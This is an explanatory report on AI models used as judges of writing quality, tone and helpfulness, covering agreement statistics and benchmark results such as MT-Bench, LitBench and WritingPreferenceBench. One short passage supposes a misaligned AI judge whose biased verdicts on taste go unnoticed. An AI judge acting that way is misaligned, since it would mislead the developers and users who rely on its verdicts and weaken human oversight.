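# Delegating judgments of writing quality, tone and helpfulness to AI evaluators

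## What is handed over when an AI judges a piece of writing?

An AI judge is a language model used to score a text or choose the better of two. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and explained that it is needed because asking people is slow and expensive, and no simple program can mark an open-ended answer. Developers now use AI judges to compare and train chatbots and to filter their output, and researchers have tried them on school essays. Many of the verdicts concern taste, such as which of two paragraphs reads better, whether a reply has the right tone, or whether an answer helps the person who asked. One such verdict seldom matters much, but AI judges now give them in very large numbers.

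For example, a man asks a chatbot for a short condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. One draft says in three plain sentences that he has heard the news, he is sorry, and she should not worry about answering. The other is two paragraphs long and reads more smoothly. It mentions her father's warmth and humour, though the man never met him, and expresses hope that her father is in a better place. A developer then shows the request and both drafts to another model and asks which is better. The model picks the longer draft and briefly explains why.

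Instead of asking for that choice, the developer could have shown the judge a single draft and asked for a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints sample instructions for both formats, and Zheng and colleagues pointed out a weakness in each. Comparing ten models with one another takes 45 pairings for every question, and comparing a hundred takes 4,950. Scoring avoids that growth, but a judge may give two slightly different drafts the same score, and scores can shift when the developer changes the judge. In practice, the format tends to depend on the purpose. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairs with collecting preferences, and single scores with jobs that need an absolute number, such as grading and feedback to students.

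The developer can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the condolence note, the rubric might require a draft to mention the loss plainly, invent nothing about the dead man, and stay under 80 words. The short draft should win easily under that rubric. Whoever wrote the rubric has then made much of the decision, and the judge only has to apply the criteria.

A reward model does a related job without instructions. Developers train it on thousands of recorded cases in which somebody chose one text over another, and it then gives any new text a score. They usually use these scores to train another model to write text that scores higher.

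### Three judgments and no answer key

Asking which note is "better" combines three questions. Writing quality is whether the sentences are clear, the words well chosen and the whole well structured. Tone is whether the manner of the text suits its reader and occasion. Helpfulness is whether the reply meets the needs of the person who asked.

Judgments of quality, tone and helpfulness may well differ for the condolence notes. An editor might think the longer draft is better written, but its tone is wrong if the two colleagues barely know each other, or if she does not believe in a better place. It is also not much help to a man who must strike out the memories before he can send it.

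The invented memories are a factual fault, and judging helpfulness involves more factual faults than judging tone or prose does. An answer with a wrong date fails the user however well it reads. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and the instructions to human raters cover helpfulness in some detail. A helpful output uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask, does not ramble, and does not assume things the user never mentioned. The instructions illustrate that last fault with an email reply that makes up the sender's plans for next weekend. They put accuracy in general under a separate heading, "truthful".

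Once the facts in a piece of writing have been checked, the remaining judgments have no answer key. Statisticians call a rater's agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement between raters who have no gold standard "reliability", as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* explains. An exam question with official point values comes fairly close to having a gold standard, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) studied AI judges in that setting. A condolence note can only be judged by how readers respond to it. Any "accuracy" figure for an AI judge of tone or prose therefore measures how often it agrees with a particular set of people.

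Human judgments of writing are not arbitrary. The contractors who ranked outputs for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two texts would agree half the time. An AI judge therefore has some human agreement to match, though much less than it would have when marking a spelling test.

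The wording of the request also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a sample scoring instruction that calls for one number from 1 to 10 covering "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", without weights. If a draft is clear but unhelpful, the judge has to decide how much each quality counts. Human judges need to be told this too. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could correctly give opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses under those two sets of instructions.

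### Where the verdicts go

Developers use AI judges to rank models. They put the same questions to several chatbots, have a judge compare the answers, and count the wins. MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, is an early example. A judge can also choose which of a system's drafts the user sees, or select text that seems good enough to train on. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists both uses and includes helpfulness and overall quality among the qualities judged. AI judges also grade people's writing, such as school-leaving essays, where the mark has consequences for the writer.

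Preferences used in training have the longest reach because they affect everything the model writes afterwards. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same request. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used such pairs to train a reward model, which scores texts so that the gap between two scores reflects the odds that a contractor would prefer one text to the other. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one means a chance of about 73% for the higher-scoring text. The language model then wrote new answers, and the reward model scored them without a person having to read them. Reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, raised the scores. An AI can also supply the preferences. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked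 a model which of two responses better fitted a principle drawn from a short written list. They then trained a reward model on a mixture of the AI's choices about harmlessness and human choices about helpfulness.

Developers have since begun to use rubrics in the same place. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) write in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that rubric-based judging attracts attention because it lets developers train models in fields where answers are otherwise difficult to check. Taste is surely such a field. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes one design, in which the judge compares two responses criterion by criterion before anything becomes a reward. People can at least see the criteria in this design, whereas nobody can look at a reward model trained on tens of thousands of choices and read off what those choices had in common.

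### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges, human or AI, give the same verdict. A well-known weakness is that two judges will often agree by chance if one verdict is much more common than the other. AI judges' verdicts can easily be this lopsided, for instance when one of the two models being compared is far better.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Write P<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement rate and P<sub>e</sub> for the rate to expect if each judge kept their own share of "A" and "B" verdicts but handed them out at random. Then

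κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of condolence notes, with the notes in each pair labelled A and B, and agree on 80.

| | Each rater says "A" half the time | Each rater says "A" 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say "A" | 40 | 80 |
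| Both say "B" | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Expected by luck | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 | −0.02 / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

The agreement rate is the same, but kappa is very different. This is because the lopsided raters in the second row never agree that B is the better note.

Almost exactly this happened in *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), where two tax law experts scored AI-written summaries of Italian court decisions from 1 to 5. One criterion was form, meaning coherence, readability, grammar and proper legal language. On 28 summaries, the experts gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly every summary had received a 4 or a 5. On legal language, where the scores varied more, kappa was above 0.6.

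Piccioli and colleagues blame the statistic, as do Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017). In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, three evaluators classified 57 medical trials on a question where almost every trial belonged in one category. Their agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. The paper recommends replacing kappa with AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and came out at 0.88 for the same data. That seems only half right, because the lopsided raters in the table would score 0.76 on AC1, more than the balanced raters' 0.6, although the lopsided raters have shown no shared ability to spot a case where B is better. A low kappa in a lopsided sample may just mean that the sample has too few bad texts to show whether the raters agree about quality.

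Papers differ in which agreement measures they report. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets are deliberately skewed, and reports the agreement rate and AC1 among other measures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both kappa and the plain agreement rate. Reporting both is probably better, ideally with the share of each verdict.

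When judges give scores on a scale, researchers usually measure agreement with a correlation, most often Spearman's. It measures how similarly two judges rank the texts, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, used kappa where raters had sorted items into categories and Spearman's correlation where they had given grades, as many others do. But a correlation doesn't show whether one judge scores higher or lower than another overall. A judge that marks every essay two points below the teacher has a correlation of 1 with the teacher but never gives the same mark. This doesn't matter when picking the best of five drafts, but it could fail a pupil near the pass mark. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore prefer the intraclass correlation,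 a related measure that also falls when one judge is consistently harsher than another.

All these numbers need to be compared with a human figure, normally human-human agreement, which is how often two people give the same verdict on the same items. That figure is easier to exceed than it sounds. If each rater independently sides with the majority on 84% of pairs, two raters will agree about 73% of the time, close to what Ouyang and colleagues found. A judge that always gives the majority verdict will agree with each rater 84% of the time. It exceeds human-human agreement because it never gives a minority verdict, even if it reads no better than the raters do. For this or a similar reason, Bavaresco and colleagues used a stricter comparison, the agreement between a single human rater and the group's pooled verdict.

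### Agreement with whom?

Most studies compare AI judges with crowd raters, who are affordable and numerous. These raters are paid or volunteer, and most had no need of the text themselves. AI judges can also be compared with skilled writers and editors, who notice faults that others miss but may also hold to conventions that ordinary readers do not care about. A third comparison is with the user who made the request. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their contractors were not the users who had written the prompts, and so might misread what those users meant. Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer, gets closer to the user; Zheng and colleagues gathered around 30,000 votes there in its first month. However, a vote records only what the user thought on reading the answer. In the condolence case, the bereaved colleague's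 opinion matters most, but nobody collects it.

The simplest way for delegation to go wrong is for the judge to have the wrong taste, matching one of these groups but not the others. It may reward length or polish where readers would not, and errors that lean the same way on every text add up instead of cancelling out. Even if each verdict is defensible on its own, applying one taste to millions of drafts could also reduce variety by steering writers and models toward the same style.

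The last worry is that an AI judge may be misaligned, meaning that its verdicts serve aims other than those of the people who rely on it. Bai and colleagues, who helped establish the use of AI judges, supported AI supervision only if the supervisor remained aligned with its makers' goals, and they warned that such supervision could obscure how decisions are made. People would soon notice a misaligned judge's errors in arithmetic, but its verdicts on which condolence note reads better could be heavily biased before anyone had grounds to object.

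## How closely do AI judges match the average rater?

The best argument for delegating matters of taste to AI judges is that, in several studies since 2023, they have agreed with a typical reader as often as another reader would. Two people comparing the same pair of condolence notes will often disagree about which is better, so an AI judge can be useful without being right in any deeper sense. A developer who used to pay one person per comparison can ask a model that meets this standard instead and get verdicts that match a typical reader's just as often, on average, and arrive in seconds.

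### GPT-4 on MT-Bench

The best-known figures come from MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions covering eight kinds of request, including writing, role play, mathematics and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. If its two verdicts differed, the result counted as a tie.

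| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Pure luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| First answer, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 66% | 67% | 33% |

People usually quote the top row, which leaves out ties. This somewhat overstates GPT-4's agreement with people, because it also leaves out the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the weaker GPT-3.5 agreed with users 83% of the time and GPT-4 87% when ties were left out. Including ties lowered the figures to 54% and 64%, which widened the gap between the models from 4 points to 10. Even so, GPT-4 was about level with a human rater on MT-Bench whether or not ties were counted.

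Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% when the two competing models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. Developers today mostly compare drafts from strong models, or several drafts from the same model, so the 70% figure is probably the better guide to current use.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues also showed them its explanation, which few later studies have done. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the human disagreement may therefore have come from inattention, which an AI judge could help with. But a fluent explanation can also persuade people to give up a sound preference, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

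### Stories and upvotes

Only ten of the 80 MT-Bench questions belong to the writing category. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judges on short stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. For each of 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, the judge has to pick the one with more upvotes. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1 and between 56% and 60% for small open models. Reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%, although they were much smaller than the leading commercial models.

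Upvotes are an odd measure of quality. Nobody on Reddit compares the two stories side by side. Readers may upvote a story if they like it, but the total also depends on how many people saw it. Fein and colleagues corrected for some of this. The winning story in each pair was always posted later, so extra time on the site can't explain its lead. Longer stories had won 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage. A reward model they trained without the length correction strongly preferred the longer story.

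The preferences that remain are those of one community. Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and some of them vote for social reasons. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a clever joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors did not usually distinguish the losing story from the winner.

Luck also affects the votes. The narrowest result Fein and colleagues allowed was 14 upvotes to 10. If readers liked two stories equally, 24 votes would split at least that unevenly more than half the time, so no judge could score 100% on LitBench. There is also no human-human agreement rate to compare with the 73%, because Reddit does not show which of the two stories a given reader would have chosen. That makes LitBench better for ranking judges than for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

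The follow-up study with human readers is less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the best reward model ranked them. Forty-six crowd workers in the US and the UK then compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. AI judges mostly choose between AI-written drafts, so this result may matter more than the 73%. Agreement probably dropped partly because the stories were more alike. If readers split almost evenly over two stories, no judge can agree with many more than half of them.

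### Newer judges and divided readers

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, found the same pattern as MT-Bench with a much newer judge. An automated pipeline developed research ideas about language models, ran small experiments and wrote reports, which GPT-5.5 then compared in pairs. To check its judgments, Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and assigned five to each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the experts' majority choice on eight of the ten pairs. The sample is small, and the 95% interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5 may not agree with experts any more often than they agree with each other.

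*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for AI-written research proposals. Two human annotators agreed 80.0% of the time on which proposal would have more impact and 86.7% of the time on which was more original. The AI judges agreed with the humans less often, 76.7% of the time on impact and 72.4% on originality. With only two annotators, this is also thin evidence, but it shows that AI judges do not always agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other.

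*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests that AI judges notice roughly what people notice in a text but weigh it differently. It covers everyday requests, such as setting a reminder or using up leftover bananas, most of them chosen because people disagree about the best reply. The majority of AI judges agreed with the majority of people in 54 of 55 cases when comparing replies on a single attribute, but in only 13 of 22 cases when judging which reply was better overall.

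*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) examines which texts models and people label differently. The tasks were yes-or-no classifications from 14 political science studies, such as whether a passage uses moral rhetoric, so they concern meaning, not quality. The three authors, all doctoral students, each labelled the same 100 texts per study, and 13 models followed the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, the models matched a given person on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, and on 66% when they disagreed.

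By a rough calculation from the published averages, the three people disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the texts in those seven tasks, and those texts account for around 60% of the cases in which a model and a person differed. If an AI judge behaves this way on writing, most of its disagreements with a reader would be over texts that another reader might also have judged differently.

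Nakamura and colleagues also hired 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three doctoral students less often than the recent models did. This supports delegation, since AI judges usually replace crowd workers. Some of the disagreement came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, and several models rose to a similar level. A rubric could also raise agreement about writing, though it would decide some questions of taste in advance.

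### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

A judge that always sides with the majority can agree with readers more often than they agree with each other, and the size of its lead depends on how readers split. Suppose 70% of readers prefer a short condolence note, A, and 30% prefer a longer one, B. Two readers picked at random both prefer A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both prefer B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A judge that always picks A agrees with a random reader 70% of the time, which is 12 points higher.

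In general, if a share *p* of readers holds the majority view, then

- two readers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²
- a judge that follows the majority agrees with a reader with probability *p*
- the judge's lead is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*).

The lead is zero when readers split evenly or are unanimous, and it peaks at 12.5 points when they split 75 to 25. AI judges should therefore look best on moderately contested material. When people nearly all agree, the possible lead is small, and the judge's own mistakes can easily put it behind. The two studies of research ideas fit this pattern quite well, since the AI judge beat the experts who agreed 58% of the time but trailed the annotators who agreed at least 80% of the time.

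The formula also gives a better target than human-human agreement. If two people agree 86.7% of the time, as they did on originality, a judge that always followed the majority could agree with individuals up to about 93% of the time. Kargupta and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.1, reached 72.4%. Artiles and colleagues collected five votes on each of ten pairs of reports, with no ties. Raters could agree 58% of the time only if the majority side cast between 36 and 39 of the 50 votes, which is the most a judge could match. GPT-5.5 matched 34, close to the best possible score.

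Zheng and colleagues were aware of the problem in 2023, so they also measured how often the majority verdict matched an individual rater's. It did for 90% of first answers and 91% of follow-ups. GPT-4's agreement rate of 85% is about halfway between another individual rater's and the majority's. The majority figures are probably a little too high, since the vote counts imply fewer than two human votes per comparison on average, so the "majority" was often just one person.

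The result still has value, because a judge has to predict which note most readers will prefer, and the small models in LitBench mostly failed to. But it shows average taste, not superior taste. The 70% would be the same whether the other 30% were clicking carelessly or were all professional editors, so measuring agreement with editors requires a separate comparison. It would also be the same if the 30% were always the same people, in which case the judge would go against their preferences every time.

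### Comparing a judge with a pooled verdict

A related mistake can make an AI judge look better than human raters when it is no better than a single rater. Researchers sometimes compare the judge with the pooled verdict of several raters but compare the raters only with each other. Pooling cancels out many of the raters' individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with the pool than with one person. The table gives the agreement rates when readers split 70 to 30.

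| Compared with | Another reader, picked at random | A judge that always picks A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader | 58% | 70% |
| The majority of five readers | 63% | 84% |
| The majority of all readers | 70% | 100% |

Every figure in the middle column is for the same ordinary reader. If a researcher compared that reader with a majority of five and then reported 58% as the rate at which people agree with each other, the reader would seem to outperform people by five points.

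Average scores have the same effect. Suppose the scores of any two raters have a correlation of *r*, and each rater is equally erratic in an independent way. One more rater's correlation with the mean of *n* others is then

*r* / √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If pairs of human raters correlate at *r* = 0.40, an AI judge exactly as erratic as one person would correlate at 0.55 with the mean of five raters. The human figure reported beside it would be 0.40, because it compares individual raters with each other.

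In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of persuasive arguments, the AI judge matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, which the paper describes as substantially above the rate at which two people agreed. Almost all of this lead comes from comparing the judge with the majority instead of with one person. The majority side held about 65% of the votes on average. If every pair had split that way, the judge would have agreed with a single person about 57% of the time, and two people would have agreed with each other about 55% of the time. The study also includes a fairer test, in which the researchers removed one person at a time and compared how well that person and the judge each agreed with the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as the removed person in 84.1% of these comparisons, which is good evidence in its favour.

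Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that when two raters disagree, a third verdict cannot make agreement worse. If one rater says A and the other says B, their agreement is zero, and a coin toss will match one of them. In the paper's simulations, a random labeller could look better than the human raters when enough of the items were uncertain.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by how much the human raters agreed. They did this for three pairs of models in MT-Bench, using only comparisons with at least three human votes and counting a tie as a verdict. When their figures are added up, GPT-4 matched the raters on 40 of the 51 comparisons where everyone agreed, and matched the majority on 39 of the 59 where 60% to 80% of raters agreed. It did better on the clear cases but still missed about one in five unanimous verdicts.

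That is a real weakness, although the comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4. Choosing only the unanimous cases guarantees 100% human agreement, and some of those cases are unanimous by chance. When readers split 70 to 30, three picked at random will all agree 37% of the time.

### How often judges pass a fair test

The fair approach is to give the judge and the human the same task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each rater in turn and tests whether the judge agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person. The judge passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons, with some allowance for being cheaper. But the test needs the same people to rate every text, which seldom happens in large collections of preferences.

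*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test draws three human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. Omar and colleagues ran it with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, covering both subjective and objective tasks. Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) with the standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) when the researchers picked the best of five prompts for each judge. Results depended mainly on the task, so a judge's good record on chatbot answers is weak evidence that it will match readers of condolence notes.

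In many of the passing cases, the panel agreed more after the swap. The 70/30 example shows why. Three readers agree pairwise 58% of the time, but replacing one of them with a judge that always picks A raises the average over the three pairs to 66%, because the panel loses some of its votes for B. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of the raters.

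## Do AI judges share the taste of skilled writers and editors?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI judges mostly don't share the taste of skilled writers and editors. General-purpose AI judges match ordinary readers fairly well, but they often scored close to chance when experienced writers or trained annotators had picked the better text. Some smaller models trained to predict preferences did better, in one case much better. Skilled readers also disagree with one another a good deal, so part of the gap is probably due to noise in the human judgments.

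### Learning from editors' corrections

Much of the early evidence comes from one group of researchers. In 2024 they released LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a trained writer's edited version. The writers made about eight edits per passage, cutting clichés, purple prose and needless explanation. These edits are useful evidence of taste because they show which version the writer preferred and which words the writer found fault with.

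*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) then merged part of LAMP with four other collections to make the Writing Quality Benchmark, which contains 4,729 verdicts on which of two texts is better written. Experts gave the verdicts in four of the five parts, and ordinary users of Chatbot Arena gave those in the fifth and largest.

The table shows how often three judges picked the preferred text. GPT-4o and o3 are general OpenAI models, and o3 reasons at length before it answers. WQRM (Writing Quality Reward Model) is a much smaller model that the researchers trained on 1,000 of the LAMP pairs.

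| Part of the benchmark | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | WQRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human texts against AI texts | 1,120 | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Long texts, human and AI | 144 | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| AI drafts and writers' edits (LAMP) | 1,206 | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Award-winning authors and student imitators | 300 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 1,959 | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
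| Mean of the five parts | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

WQRM leads o3 by ten points overall, but the first row accounts for more than half of that lead. In that row the experts preferred the human text, so a judge can score 100% just by spotting AI writing, as Pangram, a commercial AI detector, did. Without the first row, WQRM averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%. The rest of WQRM's lead comes from LAMP, the kind of text it trained on. On the other three parts, o3 matched or beat WQRM.

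The LAMP row is the most worrying for general judges. All the general models tested scored between 38% and 41% on its 1,206 pairs, which is too far below 50% to be chance. They could apparently tell the versions apart, but tended to prefer the ones the writers thought worse. Showing GPT-4o five worked examples raised its overall mean to 54.3%, but its LAMP score rose only from 37.8% to 40.3%.

The row with award-winning authors is more encouraging. People wrote both texts in those pairs, and o3 agreed with the experts about two-thirds of the time. However, passages by well-known authors could easily have been in o3's training data, which may have improved its result.

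WQRM, which had learned the taste of trained writers, did no better than chance at predicting ordinary users' votes on Arena. The general models did slightly better than chance on those votes but worse than chance on LAMP. This suggests that trained writers and ordinary users have different tastes, and that a judge can learn one without the other. The comparison is imperfect because Arena texts can run to 2,500 words, while WQRM had trained only on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words.

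Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM on new material. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and editing models produced 20 revisions of each. Nine professional writers, with three assigned to each item, then ranked the first draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest WQRM score. The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the first draft.

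Overall, the writers preferred the text that WQRM scored higher 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed with WQRM only 55% of the time when its two scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A developer could therefore use the gap between scores to decide which verdicts to trust and which to send to a person.

A later experiment in the same paper is weaker evidence. The researchers retrained WQRM and had it score human and AI writing out of 10. Award-winning authors got a median of 8.9, and language models working from a short prompt got between 4.8 and 6.6. But the researchers had trained it to score 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors as 10s, and all five also appear in the test collection.

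### Pairs matched for grammar, facts and length

Many tests of AI judges include pairs in which one text is plainly faulty. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to exclude these easy cases from their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in 51 kinds of writing, from eulogies to film scripts. Twenty AI models wrote the texts, and a filter discarded any with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.

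Eleven annotators, who had passed a writing test and taken eight hours of training, then scored the texts from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of texts if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores were at least a point apart, and the lengths did not differ greatly. The annotators were not necessarily professional writers or editors.

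Fourteen general AI judges averaged 53.9% on these pairs, and seven reward models averaged 58.2%. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model from ByteDance (where some of the researchers work), scored 68.7% in English, while o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, choosing the texts the annotators had rejected more often than the ones they preferred. The reward model RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did best, with 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

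Ying and colleagues credit that success to the design of RM-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, whereas most reward models just produce a number. But the other two RM-R1 models scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and general judges that reason at length did no better than those that don't. One very good result out of three is weak evidence for the explanation, and it is still unclear what this model learned that the others did not.

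The results vary widely by genre but rest on few pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts, and the published percentages imply about 25 pairs of poems and 23 pairs of scripts. The pairs also seem to have been loosely matched on length. The standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred English texts and 593 for the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if each text were close in length to its partner. This could have raised or lowered the scores of judges that tend to prefer long texts.

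Newer models have done slightly better on these pairs. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested eight judges on 526 of them for the creative-writing part of LongJudgeBench, a test of judges on long texts (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, 2026). They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| Judge | Score without a rubric | Verdict changed with the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
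| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% |

On 526 pairs, chance alone can easily move a score by four points, so GPT-5.2 did not clearly beat random guessing. A rubric raised its score to 57.2% but did not help the other judges. OpenAI's o3 scored about 46% on the full dataset, with both languages combined, but its instructions differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress in OpenAI's models. All the judges in the table are older than today's best ones, which may do better.

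A judge can score low because it disagrees with the annotators or because its verdict changes with the order in which a pair is shown. In the second case it is right once and wrong once, so the pair counts as half. Leaving ties and failed answers aside, DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have agreed with the annotators on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, and GPT-5.2 on only about 55%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems to share more of the annotators' taste than its overall score suggests, but its verdict often changes with the order.

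### Scoring creativity

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi tested an AI judge on scoring single texts instead of choosing between two. They took 100 human stories from the Reddit forum used for LitBench and had five recent models write 100 more. People and the AI judge scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, including originality, surprise and overall creativity.

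On the human stories, the judge's scores correlated only weakly with people's. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Spearman's but usually gives smaller values, was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail). The judge's creativity scores also seemed to measure something different from people's. They correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise, whereas people's creativity scores correlated strongly with both surprise and originality.

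The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that was well behind the best ones even at the time. Tutone and colleagues chose it because it was affordable and others could repeat the test, and they say they could not check whether models such as GPT-5 behave the same way. Llama gave almost everything top marks, with an average of 4.90 for creativity on the human stories and a perfect 5 for every AI story. Scores this close together can't rank stories well, even if the judge has good taste. A stronger judge, or one comparing two stories at a time, might avoid this problem, so the result is weak evidence about the best current judges.

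The human ratings are also noisy. The raters were 115 volunteers, some of them academics but many not, and each story received about 2.2 ratings. If two volunteers' scores for the same stories correlated at 0.3, then by the formula for pooled scores in the previous section, another volunteer's scores would correlate with the average at about 0.38, or roughly 0.25 on Kendall's scale. The judge's 0.23 for creativity would then be about as good as another volunteer's, but its 0.01 for surprise would still be a clear failure.

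### How well could a skilled reader do?

A score of 54% on matched pairs doesn't contradict the much higher scores on MT-Bench or LitBench, because matched pairs are hard by design. A judge that does badly on WritingPreferenceBench might still be good at rejecting clumsy drafts. But most choices between AI drafts are probably closer to WritingPreferenceBench than to a mixture of good and bad answers.

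It is hard to tell how well a person would score on these pairs. Requiring two of three annotators to agree can exclude a pair only when someone scores the two texts equally, because otherwise at least two of them will always choose the same text. If readers split 70 to 30, as in the earlier example, a fourth reader would match the majority of the three only 61% of the time, and a judge who always picked the text most readers prefer would match it 78% of the time.

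RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than that in English, so the annotators were probably less divided than 70 to 30, and one more annotator would probably have scored above 61%. Only two of the 14 general judges scored above 61%. Noise in the labels therefore does not explain an average of 54%, though it can explain why no judge scores 100%.

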